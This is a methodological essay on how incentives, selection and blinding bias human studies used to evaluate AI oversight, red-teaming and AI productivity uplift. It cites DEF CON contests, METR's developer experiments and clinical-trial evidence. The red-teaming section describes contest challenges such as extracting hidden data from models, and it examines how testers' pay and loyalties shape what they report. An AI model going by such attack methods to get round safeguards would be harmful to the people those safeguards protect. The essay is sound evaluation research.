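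A bigger concern is the choice of consultants as the comparison. They argued for a wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always trusted them would be right only half of the time. In ordinary use, an AI would normally give the answer it rates most likely to be correct. Recchia and colleagues used an adviser of this kind, and neither of their aids improved overall accuracy. As of their 2025 paper, they knew of no experiment in which human judges using any oversight method had done better than judges who simply consulted a modern AI that chose its own answer.

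The consultant's reliability also determines which motives are harmful. A suspicious judge loses little by rejecting the advice of a consultant that is wrong half the time. If the consultant is right 75% of the time, she will often reject a correct answer, while a judge who just wants to finish can score 75% by always agreeing.

The table compares the conditions under which people worked in the main studies.

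| Study | Pay | Knowledge of the purpose | Contact with researchers | Selection and exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | At least $20 an hour, no accuracy bonus | Reading group told what score the researchers hoped for | Long exchanges of comments; answers shown after each question | Best unassisted scorer dropped from each group of five |
| Michael and colleagues | Hourly wage, plus a leaderboard | Six of the 19 belonged to the research team | Months of work with coaching; answers shown after each session | Twelve recruited from a debate team |
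| Khan and colleagues | Contract work through Pareto | Could tell that they were judging AI arguments | Training phase and test | Nine of 30 dropped for low agreement or weak explanations |
| Rahman and colleagues | About $16 an hour for the first survey | Surveyed about COVID-19; answered before and after | Online | 68 of 650 selected, then 51 of those for debates |
| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary study | £18.16; half knew of a possible £6 bonus | Told that the AI was usually right; answered before and after | One online session | People who rushed or misunderstood the instructions replaced |
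| Recchia and colleagues, main study | $840 to $940, or $860 plus $15 per correct answer | Told that the AI was usually right; answered before and after | Several weeks, with screen recordings | Chosen for commitment in a trial task |
| Carro and colleagues | Paid work through Prolific | Answered before and after | One online session; a coordinator led group discussions | Approval rate of 95% required |
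| Liu and colleagues | $4.50, plus $0.50 if correct | Bias mentioned only after the verdict | One online session | Approval rate of 100% required; 31 of 400 excluded |

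## How do red-teamers' rewards and loyalties shape what they report?

Red-teamers have no complete list of a system's failures to check against, so a team that reports 40 can't know whether there are 41 or 4,000. The report does show that the system can fail in those 40 ways, because one good example is enough to show that a failure is possible. In 2026, for instance, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tested whether AI apps leak data. One of the first observations in *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, was that simple prompts can be enough to cause a leak.

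The number of failures supports a much weaker claim, because it depends on three things:

failures reported = attempts × failures per attempt × share of failures reported

The number of failures red-teamers report depends on how many attempts they make, how often those attempts succeed, and how many of the successes they report. Only the success rate depends on the system, and it also depends on the testers' skill and where they look. Piece rates affect how many attempts people make, prizes affect what they look for, and loyalty or a contract can affect what they report.

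### Paid by the conversation

In one of the first large red-teaming studies, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) asked 324 US crowdworkers to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation with Anthropic's models (*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). They made 38,961 attempts. Most of the workers (307) came from MTurk and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, whether or not they succeeded. The other 17 came from Upwork and earned $20 an hour.

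The MTurk workers could earn more by finishing conversations quickly. Some reused a template and changed only a word or two each time, which Ganguli and colleagues attribute to the pay. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, so the types of failure in the data depend heavily on their habits.

The workers also scored their own success from 0 to 4. By this measure, about 35% of attempts succeeded, though that figure is partly a matter of opinion. Three other people then rated each of 1,000 conversations. When the researchers reduced the scores to success or failure, agreement among all four raters was 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.55 when they excluded the rating from the person who had made the attempt.

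The comparisons between models are stronger evidence, because Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random and didn't name the models. Differences in pay and effort should therefore mostly cancel out, and the main results held after adjusting for each worker's ability. But the effect of model size depended on the measure used. Larger models were not clearly easier or harder to attack according to the workers' own ratings, while models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew according to an automatic harmfulness score. That score also depended partly on the workers, because the scoring model was trained on their choices of the more harmful of two replies.

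### Points at DEF CON

In August 2023, visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas competed to find failures in eight language models from different companies. According to the organisers' initial figures in *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people had 17,469 conversations in two and a half days. They submitted 6,384 of these for grading, and the graders accepted 2,702, or about 42%.

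Players chose from 21 challenges and earned points for each one they completed, according to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*. The broadcaster KQED reported that getting a model to produce false claims, for example, was worth 20 points. The top three players each won a graphics processor worth $4,500. They ranked in order of how many failures they had found, with 21, 19 and 18 accepted submissions worth an average of 20 to 24 points each.

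Because players chose their own challenges, their effort was spread very unevenly. They tried to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number in 2,350 conversations, but tested whether models treated minority and majority groups inconsistently in only 191. Ranking problems by the number of failures found would therefore partly reflect which challenges players liked.

The organisers also thought the rules had discouraged exploration. Conversations averaged about ten turns, and players could keep working on the same conversation until the model failed. AI Village, which hosted the contest, advises others in its *Generative Red Team Recap* to limit turns in easier challenges. If each conversation allows only one turn, a player who takes 12 turns has to try 12 different things instead of spending them all on one.

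Points also depended on expert graders, who sometimes disagreed. One player got a model to say that doctors have more value than people in other professions, and the graders couldn't agree on whether this was a failure. Rules like these can reward players for learning what graders accept, just as agreement bonuses reward raters for learning a client's opinions.

The companies set conditions for their cooperation. Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, told CyberScoop, "We have agreements that are more constraining than I'd like." The data did not identify which company had made each model. According to the final report's executive summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), some models had little safety training while others had extra layers of protection, so the overall acceptance rate averages very different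 systems. Employees of Cohere and Google were among the report's authors, and the companies saw it before publication, although the authors described their analysis as independent.

### Paying for severe or novel failures

The next year's event rewarded participants for documenting flaws in a single model instead of collecting one-off failures from many, as CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) explains. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 people prepared 200 flaw reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available in bounties. A grand prize for the best single submission, described in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, also gave people a reason to look for one serious flaw instead of many small ones.

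Participants submitted about 0.4 reports each in 2024, compared with 2.8 conversations each in 2023. A flaw report took more work than a conversation, and participants had to convince a panel that played the part of the model's vendor, so the drop doesn't show that the 2024 model was seven times safer. According to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, the panel came from two research institutes. One, the Allen Institute for AI, had made the model, so it had a stake in which flaws the panel accepted.

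Bounty organisers can also refuse to pay for duplicates. In a contest run with the UK's AI Security Institute, the company Gray Swan ranked people by their number of unique breaks and then by speed. The top five all had 924, which suggests that they had found every break that could count. Counting only unique breaks removes the reward for repeating a success, but it doesn't remove the preference for easy failures over severe ones.

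Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025), in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, tested how paying red-teamers for novelty affects what they find. In two experiments on Prolific, they paid some people for getting a model to produce harassment and others for getting harassment that was also unlike earlier findings. Software scored each reply for harassment and novelty. People paid for novelty searched new areas and found more novel failures, but they had more trouble getting the model to produce harassment at all. A novelty bonus can therefore make the same system look safer if researchers only count failures.

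To separate the effect of novelty from that of higher pay, Rehse and colleagues capped the novelty group's bonuses at the control group's level in one experiment and set that level as a minimum in the other. The results come from a draft and concern one kind of harm, but they are much better evidence than a comparison of two contests.

### What loyal testers leave out

Murrie randomly assigned forensic experts to a side, but nobody appears to have done the same with red-teamers, so the evidence on their loyalty comes mainly from interviews. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or closely related work. One outsourced red-teamer said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another interviewee's team broke into the systems behind an AI weather-forecasting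 product. The managers were furious and ordered the team to stop, although the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

This kind of pressure is strongest against severe findings. Eleven of the interviewees said red-teaming began only after the software had been built, when a fault in the basic design is expensive to fix and may delay the release. Red-teamers are also often junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Testers with so little authority may find it safer to report small faults that the engineers can fix quickly.

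Some employers also narrowed the search in advance. At a social media company, four staff members divided up a list of forbidden keywords and discussed nothing else. This produces many easily counted findings but won't reveal harms that aren't on the list. Ren and colleagues found some of their participants through other participants, so their interviews show that these pressures exist but not how common they are.

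Confidentiality agreements, which companies use to share unfinished models safely, can also keep safety problems from the companies themselves. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 people for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* and found that contractors often did not tell the client about a safety problem because they wanted to be free to write or speak about it later without breaking their agreement. One interviewee suggested that governments and foundations should pay red-teamers instead, to remove the conflict of interest.

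Independent researchers are freer to publish. In Ren and colleagues' study, academic red-teamers said they often took their findings directly to regulators, which people in industry mostly avoided. But outsiders depend on companies for access. AI Village had to arrange special accounts for the 2023 contest because companies might have banned ordinary accounts for repeated requests about inappropriate topics. Even an established evaluator may have to accept conditions, as METR did when it gave Anthropic a veto over publishing its review.

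Distress can also keep red-teamers from looking for some harms. They have to imagine and act as malicious people, which *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) treats as a workplace safety problem. Most companies in Ren and colleagues' study offered no formal psychological support, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that little research exists on the psychological effects. Ganguli and colleagues sensibly told workers to choose only topics they felt able to deal with. Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common topics in the conversations that reviewers labelled, perhaps partly because workers preferred to avoid them.

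The table compares the incentives in four common arrangements. Actual contracts vary, so these are tendencies.

| Arrangement | What the tester gains from | Findings this favours | When she may stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Salary, promotion, good relations with colleagues | Many small faults that are quick to fix | When a severe fault would delay a release |
| Contractors under confidentiality terms | A fee and the next contract | Whatever the client asks for, often many findings | When a finding would annoy the client or limit what she can say later |
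| Bounty hunters paid per finding | Each accepted report | Many easy findings, unless severity or novelty pays more | When a fault is out of scope, already known or hard to prove |
| Independent researchers | Publications and reputation | Novel and severe findings | When the result is routine, or publishing could cost them access |

### The same failure rate with different counts

Suppose two systems each fail in 2% of attempts, and testers spend 100 hours on each. System A's testers earn an hourly wage and make 10 attempts an hour. System B's testers earn a fee for each failure they find, so they hurry and make 30.

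| | System A, paid by the hour | System B, paid per finding |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Failures found | 20 | 60 |
| Failures per hour | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Failures per 100 attempts | 2 | 2 |

System B looks three times worse by the raw count. Dividing by hours doesn't help, because how people were paid changed how much they did in an hour. Dividing by attempts gives the right answer here, but only if everyone defines an attempt the same way. If one team counts a 12-turn conversation as one attempt and another counts it as 12, their rates aren't comparable.

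Failures per attempt can still mislead if payment changes what people try. Suppose both systems also have a weak spot where 20% of attempts succeed. The hourly testers notice it and move on, but those paid per finding spend half of their 3,000 attempts there. They find 1,500 × 0.02 + 1,500 × 0.20 = 330 failures, or 11 per 100 attempts. System B looks more than five times worse, although the two are identical.

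Counting each distinct fault once prevents this but creates another problem, because new faults become harder to find as testing continues. Suppose each system has 50 faults, and each fault turns up in one attempt out of 2,500. The expected number of distinct faults found after *n* attempts is

50 × [1 − (1 − 1/2,500)ⁿ]

This gives about 16.5 faults after 1,000 attempts and 34.9 after 3,000. If system A gets 1,000 attempts and system B gets 3,000, the rate per 1,000 attempts is 16.5 for A and only 11.6 for B, so the system that people tested more looks safer. Comparing the first 1,000 attempts on each system avoids this error.

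None of these rates accounts for the testers' skill or the severity of what they find, even though one usable set of instructions for a weapon matters more than 20 rude replies. Randomly assigning the same group of testers to unnamed systems, at the same pay, controls for differences in skill and effort much better than any later adjustment.

### When testers find nothing

If *n* attempts produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A tester may report "no failures found" after a thousand attempts, which suggests a rate below 0.3%. A tester on a flat fee may report the same thing after giving up at 20, when the rate could still be as high as 14%.

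Even a thousand attempts are evidence only about the kinds of attack that people tried. None of the 38,961 attempts in Ganguli and colleagues' data involved writing code, although the models' training data included code. In informal tests, Anthropic staff also found types of attack that succeeded but were missing from the data.

How reassuring it is to find nothing depends on how likely the tester was to find a fault and report it. Suppose there is an even chance that a system has a serious fault. If *d* is the chance that a tester would find and report it, the chance that the fault exists after she reports nothing is

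(1 − d) / (2 − d)

| Tester | Chance of reporting a fault that exists | Chance that the fault exists after no report |
|---|---|---|
| Persists and reports everything | 90% | 9% |
| Persists but withholds half of what she finds | 45% | 35% |
| Gives up early | 20% | 44% |

A report of no findings barely changes the original 50% if the tester gave up early, and it is not much more reassuring if the tester was skilled but couldn't speak freely. Developers who announce that red-teamers found nothing should therefore say how many attempts the red-teamers made, what they would have earned for a finding, and whether their contracts allowed them to report one.

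## What happens when participants do not want to work without AI?

An uplift study needs an arm without AI so that researchers can compare how people perform with and without it. People in that arm have to give up a tool that many of them now use every day. Some refuse to take part, some avoid the tasks they would hate to do without AI, and others may use a chatbot anyway.

Tests of AI-assisted oversight can also be skewed when participants refuse to work without AI. To learn whether an AI assistant helps reviewers find faults in code, a company has to persuade some of them to work without it. If the reviewers who depend on the assistant most decline, the company will learn mainly about those who depend on it less.

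### Two experiments with programmers

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compares two experiments with experienced programmers who maintain open-source software. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 developers listed real tasks from their own projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task.

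Randomising tasks instead of people lets researchers compare each developer's work with and without AI, so differences in skill largely cancel out. It also means everyone must do about half of their tasks without AI.

In the first experiment, tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI. They had predicted beforehand that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Fortune reported that the slowdown surprised both the researchers and the developers.

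The second experiment began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first experiment. METR (2026) reports these results:

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025, returning developers | Late 2025, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in task time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
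| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither estimate alone shows that AI saved time. The change from +19% to −18% is also a poor measure of how much the tools improved, because the ten people who returned were still willing to do half their tasks without AI. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but bases this mostly on conversations with them. It considers the experiment's data very weak evidence about the size of the change.

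### Refused, withheld and unfinished tasks

The main reason for this caution is that more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These developers expected the most from it. METR attributes the refusals mainly to these higher expectations, but thinks the lower pay also contributed.

A simple calculation shows how lower pay could have this effect. Developers were working on their own projects, so the fee partly compensated them for losing AI half of the time. If losing it costs a developer V dollars an hour, taking part is worthwhile when

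hourly pay > V/2

If a study pays $150 an hour, anyone who values AI at less than $300 an hour would join. Cutting the pay to $50 lowers that limit to $100, so the study loses everyone who values AI at between $100 and $300 an hour. Curiosity and paperwork also affect real developers' decisions, but a pay cut should still drive away the developers who value AI most first.

Those who joined could still choose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% told the researchers they had left some out because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

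Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on tasks that would fill 70% of a developer's working hours without AI, and 60% on the rest. The true saving is

0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 60% = 25%

The researchers will measure 10% if she submits only the first kind, and about 19% if she also submits half of the second kind. Collecting more tasks or timing them more carefully would not correct the error, because the missing tasks never enter the data.

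Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of them. This can distort the result even when developers submit all their tasks to the study. For example, a developer might have equal numbers of tasks that take one hour and ten hours by hand, and an AI that halves both times. With AI, she finishes them all, in 2.75 hours on average. Without it, she finishes only the short ones, in one hour on average. A researcher who compared these averages would conclude that AI nearly tripled the time.

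The real analysis was less naive. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reconstructs the model as

log(actual time) = a + b × (1 if AI allowed, otherwise 0) + c × log(forecast time without AI)

The estimated change in time is eᵇ − 1. Because the model includes the developer's forecast, it compares long tasks with other long tasks, which would remove most of the error in the example. It can't remove the error that arises if developers were more likely to abandon unexpectedly hard tasks when they had no AI.

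### Would the missing tasks have shown a large benefit?

Developers withheld tasks because they expected AI to help with them, but in the first experiment their expectations were badly wrong. If people can't tell which tasks AI speeds up, their choice of which tasks to withhold might not bias the result much.

TFD used the developers' forecasts to examine this. AI reduced task time by about 6% across the whole second experiment, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. This suggests that the forecasts had some predictive value. However, the gap could be partly luck, because TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying others and finding that higher ones gave bigger differences, and didn't estimate the uncertainty.

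The size of the bias also depends on how much work is missing, which nobody measured. The 30% to 50% figure is only the share of developers who withheld any tasks. If the missing tasks made up a fifth of the work and AI halved the time they took, the overall saving would rise from 6% to about 15%. TFD reached 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains. These assumptions are deliberately generous, since METR believes selection affected only a minority of tasks and developers.

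Adding the missing tasks back could overstate the benefit, because, as in the dispute over Claude Mythos Preview, some of the time saved may be on tasks that people would never have done by hand. In a note on how AI changes people's choice of tasks, METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift and shows that, for someone who divides her time sensibly,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

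Old tasks are the ones a participant did before AI was available, and new tasks are the ones she chooses now. Suppose she used to spend an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a code change, and she starts making eight a day while still writing four documents. Her old tasks would now take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI and take eight with it, an uplift of 50%. The increase in the value of her work is somewhere between the two.

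The gap between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new ones widens as AI improves. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 67% on old tasks and 200% on new ones. In METR's example, where the two kinds of work matter equally, the value of the developer's work rises by 124%. So even if participants withheld no tasks, a study could exaggerate the benefit if they had filled their lists with tasks that are worth doing only because AI makes them quick.

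The second experiment had other problems, which METR judged less severe. Some developers produced work of different quality with AI, for instance with more tests or documentation. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran. If an agent runs for an hour and needs ten minutes of attention, it isn't clear whether the task took an hour or ten minutes.

### Later measurements

Since then, METR's researchers have tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In February 2026, Amy Deng used records of AI coding sessions to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI. By this estimate, seven of METR's technical staff worked between 1.5 and 13 times faster on the tasks they did with AI (METR, 2026). Deng called this a soft upper limit and believed the true productivity gain was substantially lower, because people use AI most where it helps most.

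In November 2026, METR published *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, a pilot in which all participants worked on speeding up the same program for training an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

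Participants in this design couldn't withhold tasks, and those who disliked working without AI had no reason to refuse. The design also counts only active human time, which excludes the hours when an agent works alone. But the result measures one model's advantage over another, not over working without AI. It also comes from a single task with a clear numerical goal, which suits AI better than much research does.

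In oversight, comparing two assistants can help a company choose between them if it has already decided to use one, but it doesn't show whether people catch more faults with an assistant than without. The direction of the bias from refusal is also harder to predict in oversight than in programming. Reviewers who won't work without AI may be the ones it helps most, but they may also be the ones who have stopped checking its output. If they have stopped checking, a study without them would make assisted review look safer than it is.

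### A control arm that slows down or cheats

People who agree to work without AI may still do so half-heartedly. One developer in the second experiment compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If they work slowly or carelessly, the AI looks better than it is, whereas refusal and withheld tasks usually make it look worse. The experiment can't show how much this affected the results, because a slow task without AI could reflect either low motivation or the difficulty of the work.

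Some participants will also be out of practice at working without AI. The measurement should include this effect when a company wants to know what would happen if its AI service failed tomorrow, but the effect is misleading when the company wants to know how its staff compare with people who have never relied on AI.

Secret use of AI has the opposite effect to discouragement. Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination, where people in the control arm use AI themselves, from spillover, where they get the AI's advice from people who have access to it. One practitioner they interviewed expected cheating to be a much bigger problem than in drug trials, where the control group usually can't obtain the drug.

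The table takes a task that people do in ten hours without AI and eight with it.

| What happens in the arm without AI | Average time without AI | Time with AI | Measured saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone works normally | 10 hours | 8 hours | 20% |
| Everyone is discouraged and takes an hour longer | 11 hours | 8 hours | 27% |
| Half secretly use AI | 9 hours | 8 hours | 11% |
| Half secretly use AI and the rest are discouraged | 9.5 hours | 8 hours | 16% |

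The last result is fairly close to the truth, but only because two errors happen to offset each other.

Even a control group that obeys the rule against using AI may get some help from it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a proposed standard for how developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. An appendix gives preliminary advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It warns that search engines increasingly include AI and that websites contain AI-written text. Some studies therefore try to limit the control group to an internet like that of 2023, which is difficult to recreate.

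According to the appendix, participants may also consult a chatbot after hours, or share information if they know one another. Some people break the rules through carelessness or because nobody explained the rules clearly. Researchers should therefore say what they did to prevent violations and report notable cases.

### Standing in for a determined attacker

In a study of workplace productivity, the AI looks more helpful if participants assigned to work without it become discouraged, and less helpful if they secretly use it. In a misuse study, secret use makes a model look safer because it narrows the gap between people with and without the AI. A developer hoping for a reassuring result therefore has less reason to check for secret use.

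Cost and security rules often determine who stands in for attackers in misuse studies (the proxy population). In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, laboratory employees played the novices. McCaslin and colleagues caution that AI company staff may have more technical skill than many attackers, and that people with security clearance may have more expert knowledge. Coworkers may also help each other in a study meant to measure what individuals can do.

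How long people persist can change the measured uplift even if the AI's contribution to each attempt stays the same. Suppose an attempt at a difficult task succeeds 10% of the time without AI and 20% of the time with it. If attempts are independent, someone who makes *n* of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| Attempts before giving up | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference |
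|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 5 | 41% | 67% | 26 points |
| 30 | 96% | nearly 100% | 4 points |

A study of volunteers who give up after one attempt would underestimate how much the AI helps someone who makes five attempts. It would overestimate how much the AI helps someone who makes 30, and badly underestimate how dangerous that person is without AI. Researchers should report the success rates with and without AI, as well as the difference between them.

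Pay is the most practical way to make people persist. McCaslin and colleagues say that incentives may dramatically affect performance and should aim to make participants about as motivated as the people in the threat scenario. They suggest an hourly wage that suits participants' skills, with bonuses for reaching milestones. Pay can get participants to work longer, but it probably can't reproduce an attacker's ideology or willingness to take risks.

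They also warn that a bonus gives people a reason to break the rules. The temptation grows with the size of the bonus and with how much the AI helps. Suppose that using AI would raise a control participant's chance of earning the bonus from 20% to 40%. Cheating would then be worth an average of $20 to her if the bonus were $100, and $200 if it were $1,000. If a stronger model raised her chance to 60%, cheating for the $1,000 bonus would be worth an average of $400.

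Paskov and colleagues describe a fundamental trade-off in setting incentives. Weak incentives may reduce cheating, but they also make participants less like a motivated attacker. Some of the practitioners they interviewed wanted incentives for following the rules, so that researchers wouldn't have to rely only on monitoring and detection.

The trade-off matters for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of whether AI models help beginners in a laboratory. The paper notes that leading models already beat experts on written tests of biological knowledge. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete a set of tasks. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use AI models from three leading companies.

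Participants with AI had no statistically significant advantage on the hardest measure, completing all the core tasks, although they did better on 16 of 17 other comparisons. Secret AI use in the internet-only group would have hidden some of the benefit, and participants had many evenings over the eight weeks when they could have used it. Discouragement in that group would have made the benefit look larger than it was. The study also tested mid-2025 models, which are now well behind the best. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees adds that finding no uplift on one route to misuse doesn't rule out uplift on others.

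Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, still considers it very informative (METR, 2026). He says the result surprised most of the specialists and forecasters and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The trial also showed how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement that a comparison of two AI models could not have settled.

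## Which safeguards work, and what does each cost?

Researchers have studied blinding more than any other safeguard, because clinical trials have relied on it since about 1950. They can blind the participants, the assessors who score the outcome, or the analysts who compare the arms. In an oversight experiment, the assessors might grade written fault reports or decide whether a chatbot's reply was harmful. Blinding them keeps their hopes for one arm from affecting its scores.

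### Two assessors for the same patients

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, analysed 21 trials that had the same outcome scored both by assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received and by assessors who did not. Most of the outcomes required judgment, such as whether a wound had healed. For each trial, the researchers divided the treatment's odds ratio from the unblinded assessments by its odds ratio from the blinded ones. The average result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average.

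Suppose half of the untreated patients fail to recover, and blinded assessors put the treatment's odds ratio for failure at 0.80. Then 44% of treated patients fail to recover. Multiplying 0.80 by 0.64 gives an odds ratio of 0.51, which would put the failure rate at 34% and raise the apparent benefit from 6 percentage points to 16.

High agreement between graders is poor evidence that they are impartial. In a typical trial, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients, but changing the verdict on only about 3% would have removed the exaggeration of the treatment's benefit. Unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients and 18% fewer among controls.

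*Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, a larger update by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, covered 66 trials with 9,451 patients and found an average exaggeration of 29%.

### Why MetaBLIND found no difference

Hróbjartsson also worked on the MetaBLIND study, which seems to contradict these results. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020) took 142 meta-analyses, each combining several trials on the same medical question, and compared the blinded and unblinded trials within each one. For the blinding of assessors of subjective outcomes, they had 397 trials. To the team's surprise, the average ratio was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), and it was no lower for the most subjective outcomes.

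The ranges from the 2012 study and MetaBLIND overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so a true exaggeration of about 10% would fit both. But the 66-trial update again found a large bias, and *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that four earlier comparisons of whole trials also averaged 1.01. The results seem to depend on the method, so chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

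Comparing blinded and unblinded assessors of the same patients mainly isolates the effect of blinding, whereas separate trials can differ in many other ways. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and may also find smaller benefits. Suppose a treatment's true odds ratio is 0.70 in carefully controlled trials with blinding and 0.875 in everyday trials without it. If unblinded assessors exaggerate the benefit, lowering the odds ratio by 20%, the everyday trials will report 0.875 × 0.80 = 0.70, and comparing the two kinds of trial will not reveal the bias.

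The two methods also cover different trials. Of the 21 trials with both kinds of assessor, 15 tested surgery or another procedure, so they may show more bias than usual. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) point out in *The impact of blinding on trial results* that researchers may be more likely to use blinding where they expect bias. The unblinded trials in a comparison like MetaBLIND may then be the ones where blinding matters least. Blinded and unblinded trials also look more alike when assessors guess the treatment or reports wrongly describe who was blinded. Some trials could therefore have a large bias even if the average difference is small.

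Reviews of the literature support blinding assessors but differ on the size of the effect. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, estimated the ratio at 0.69 for subjective outcomes and rated the evidence as highly certain. Pitre and colleagues estimated it at 0.86 from trials with both blinded and unblinded assessors, and called the effect of blinding modest.

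If the graders in an oversight study helped build the assistant and must judge how serious a fault is, the study is more like the 21 trials than the average trial. Blinding them usually takes little work. Someone outside the grading team removes the labels and mixes the reports from both arms. Some reports will still mention the assistant or read like AI text, and editing those passages may remove part of what the graders should be judging. Researchers can measure the remaining bias by also having an unblinded grader score a random quarter of the reports. Pitre and colleagues recommend building small experiments of this kind into trials.

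If a study has an answer key, blinding the graders adds little because they have little to judge. The people who write the key should still finish it before they see any participants' answers.

### Blinding analysts and participants

Analysts can favour a result by choosing which outliers to exclude, which subgroups to examine or which statistical model to use. In analysis blinding, they develop the analysis on an altered copy of the data, such as one with scores shuffled among participants, and see the real results only when the analysis is final. Removing the names of the arms is not enough in an AI study, because chat logs may exist for only one arm and would identify it.

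In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023), 120 teams analysed the same data, 59 using analysis blinding and 61 using preregistration, which means publishing an analysis plan in advance. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, and both methods took about the same time. This doesn't show that the blinded teams' answers were more accurate. Pitre and colleagues found only one study with data on whether blinding statisticians changes a trial's result, and it was inconclusive. The main reason to blind analysts is therefore that it takes little extra time.

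Blinding participants has the largest measured effect, at least when they report their own outcomes. Moustgaard and colleagues describe a review of 12 trials that randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded part. In trials of complementary or alternative medicine, unblinded patients' reports exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations. Wang and colleagues give a ratio of 0.36 for such reports. That is almost exactly what 0.56 standard deviations converts to, so the two figures probably come from the same few trials and aren't independent evidence.

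Rating an assistant's helpfulness is similar to reporting one's own pain, which is another reason to distrust ratings from people who know which tool they had. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* adds that when participants know which group they are in, more people drop out of the control group than the treated group, much as programmers abandoned tasks they had to do without AI.

Researchers can rarely blind participants in a chat study. Paskov and colleagues describe expectancy effects as a familiar problem that standard remedies don't adequately address in studies of language models.

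### Hiding the purpose

A participant who sees only one condition has less chance to work out what the researchers are comparing. A judge who reads only debates, for example, may never learn that other judges questioned a consultant. This protection requires more people. If each person's scores in two conditions have a correlation of *r*, and everyone does the same number of tasks per condition, a design with one condition per person needs

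2 / (1 − r)

times as many participants for the same precision. With a correlation of 0.5, it needs four times as many, and with 0.7 nearly seven times. That is a high price for removing a demand effect of perhaps 0.1 standard deviations in an anonymous online study. A team of eight contractors would have to grow to 32, although they are the people most likely to know the hypothesis.

Researchers can word their instructions neutrally, for example by calling an assistant "the tool" and leaving out the score they hope for. Bowman and colleagues included such a score in their instructions for the reading task. Experiments on demand effects give little direct evidence that neutral wording helps, since telling online participants the hypothesis outright barely affected them. It is still worth using because it takes only a few minutes and may have more effect on participants who read carefully.

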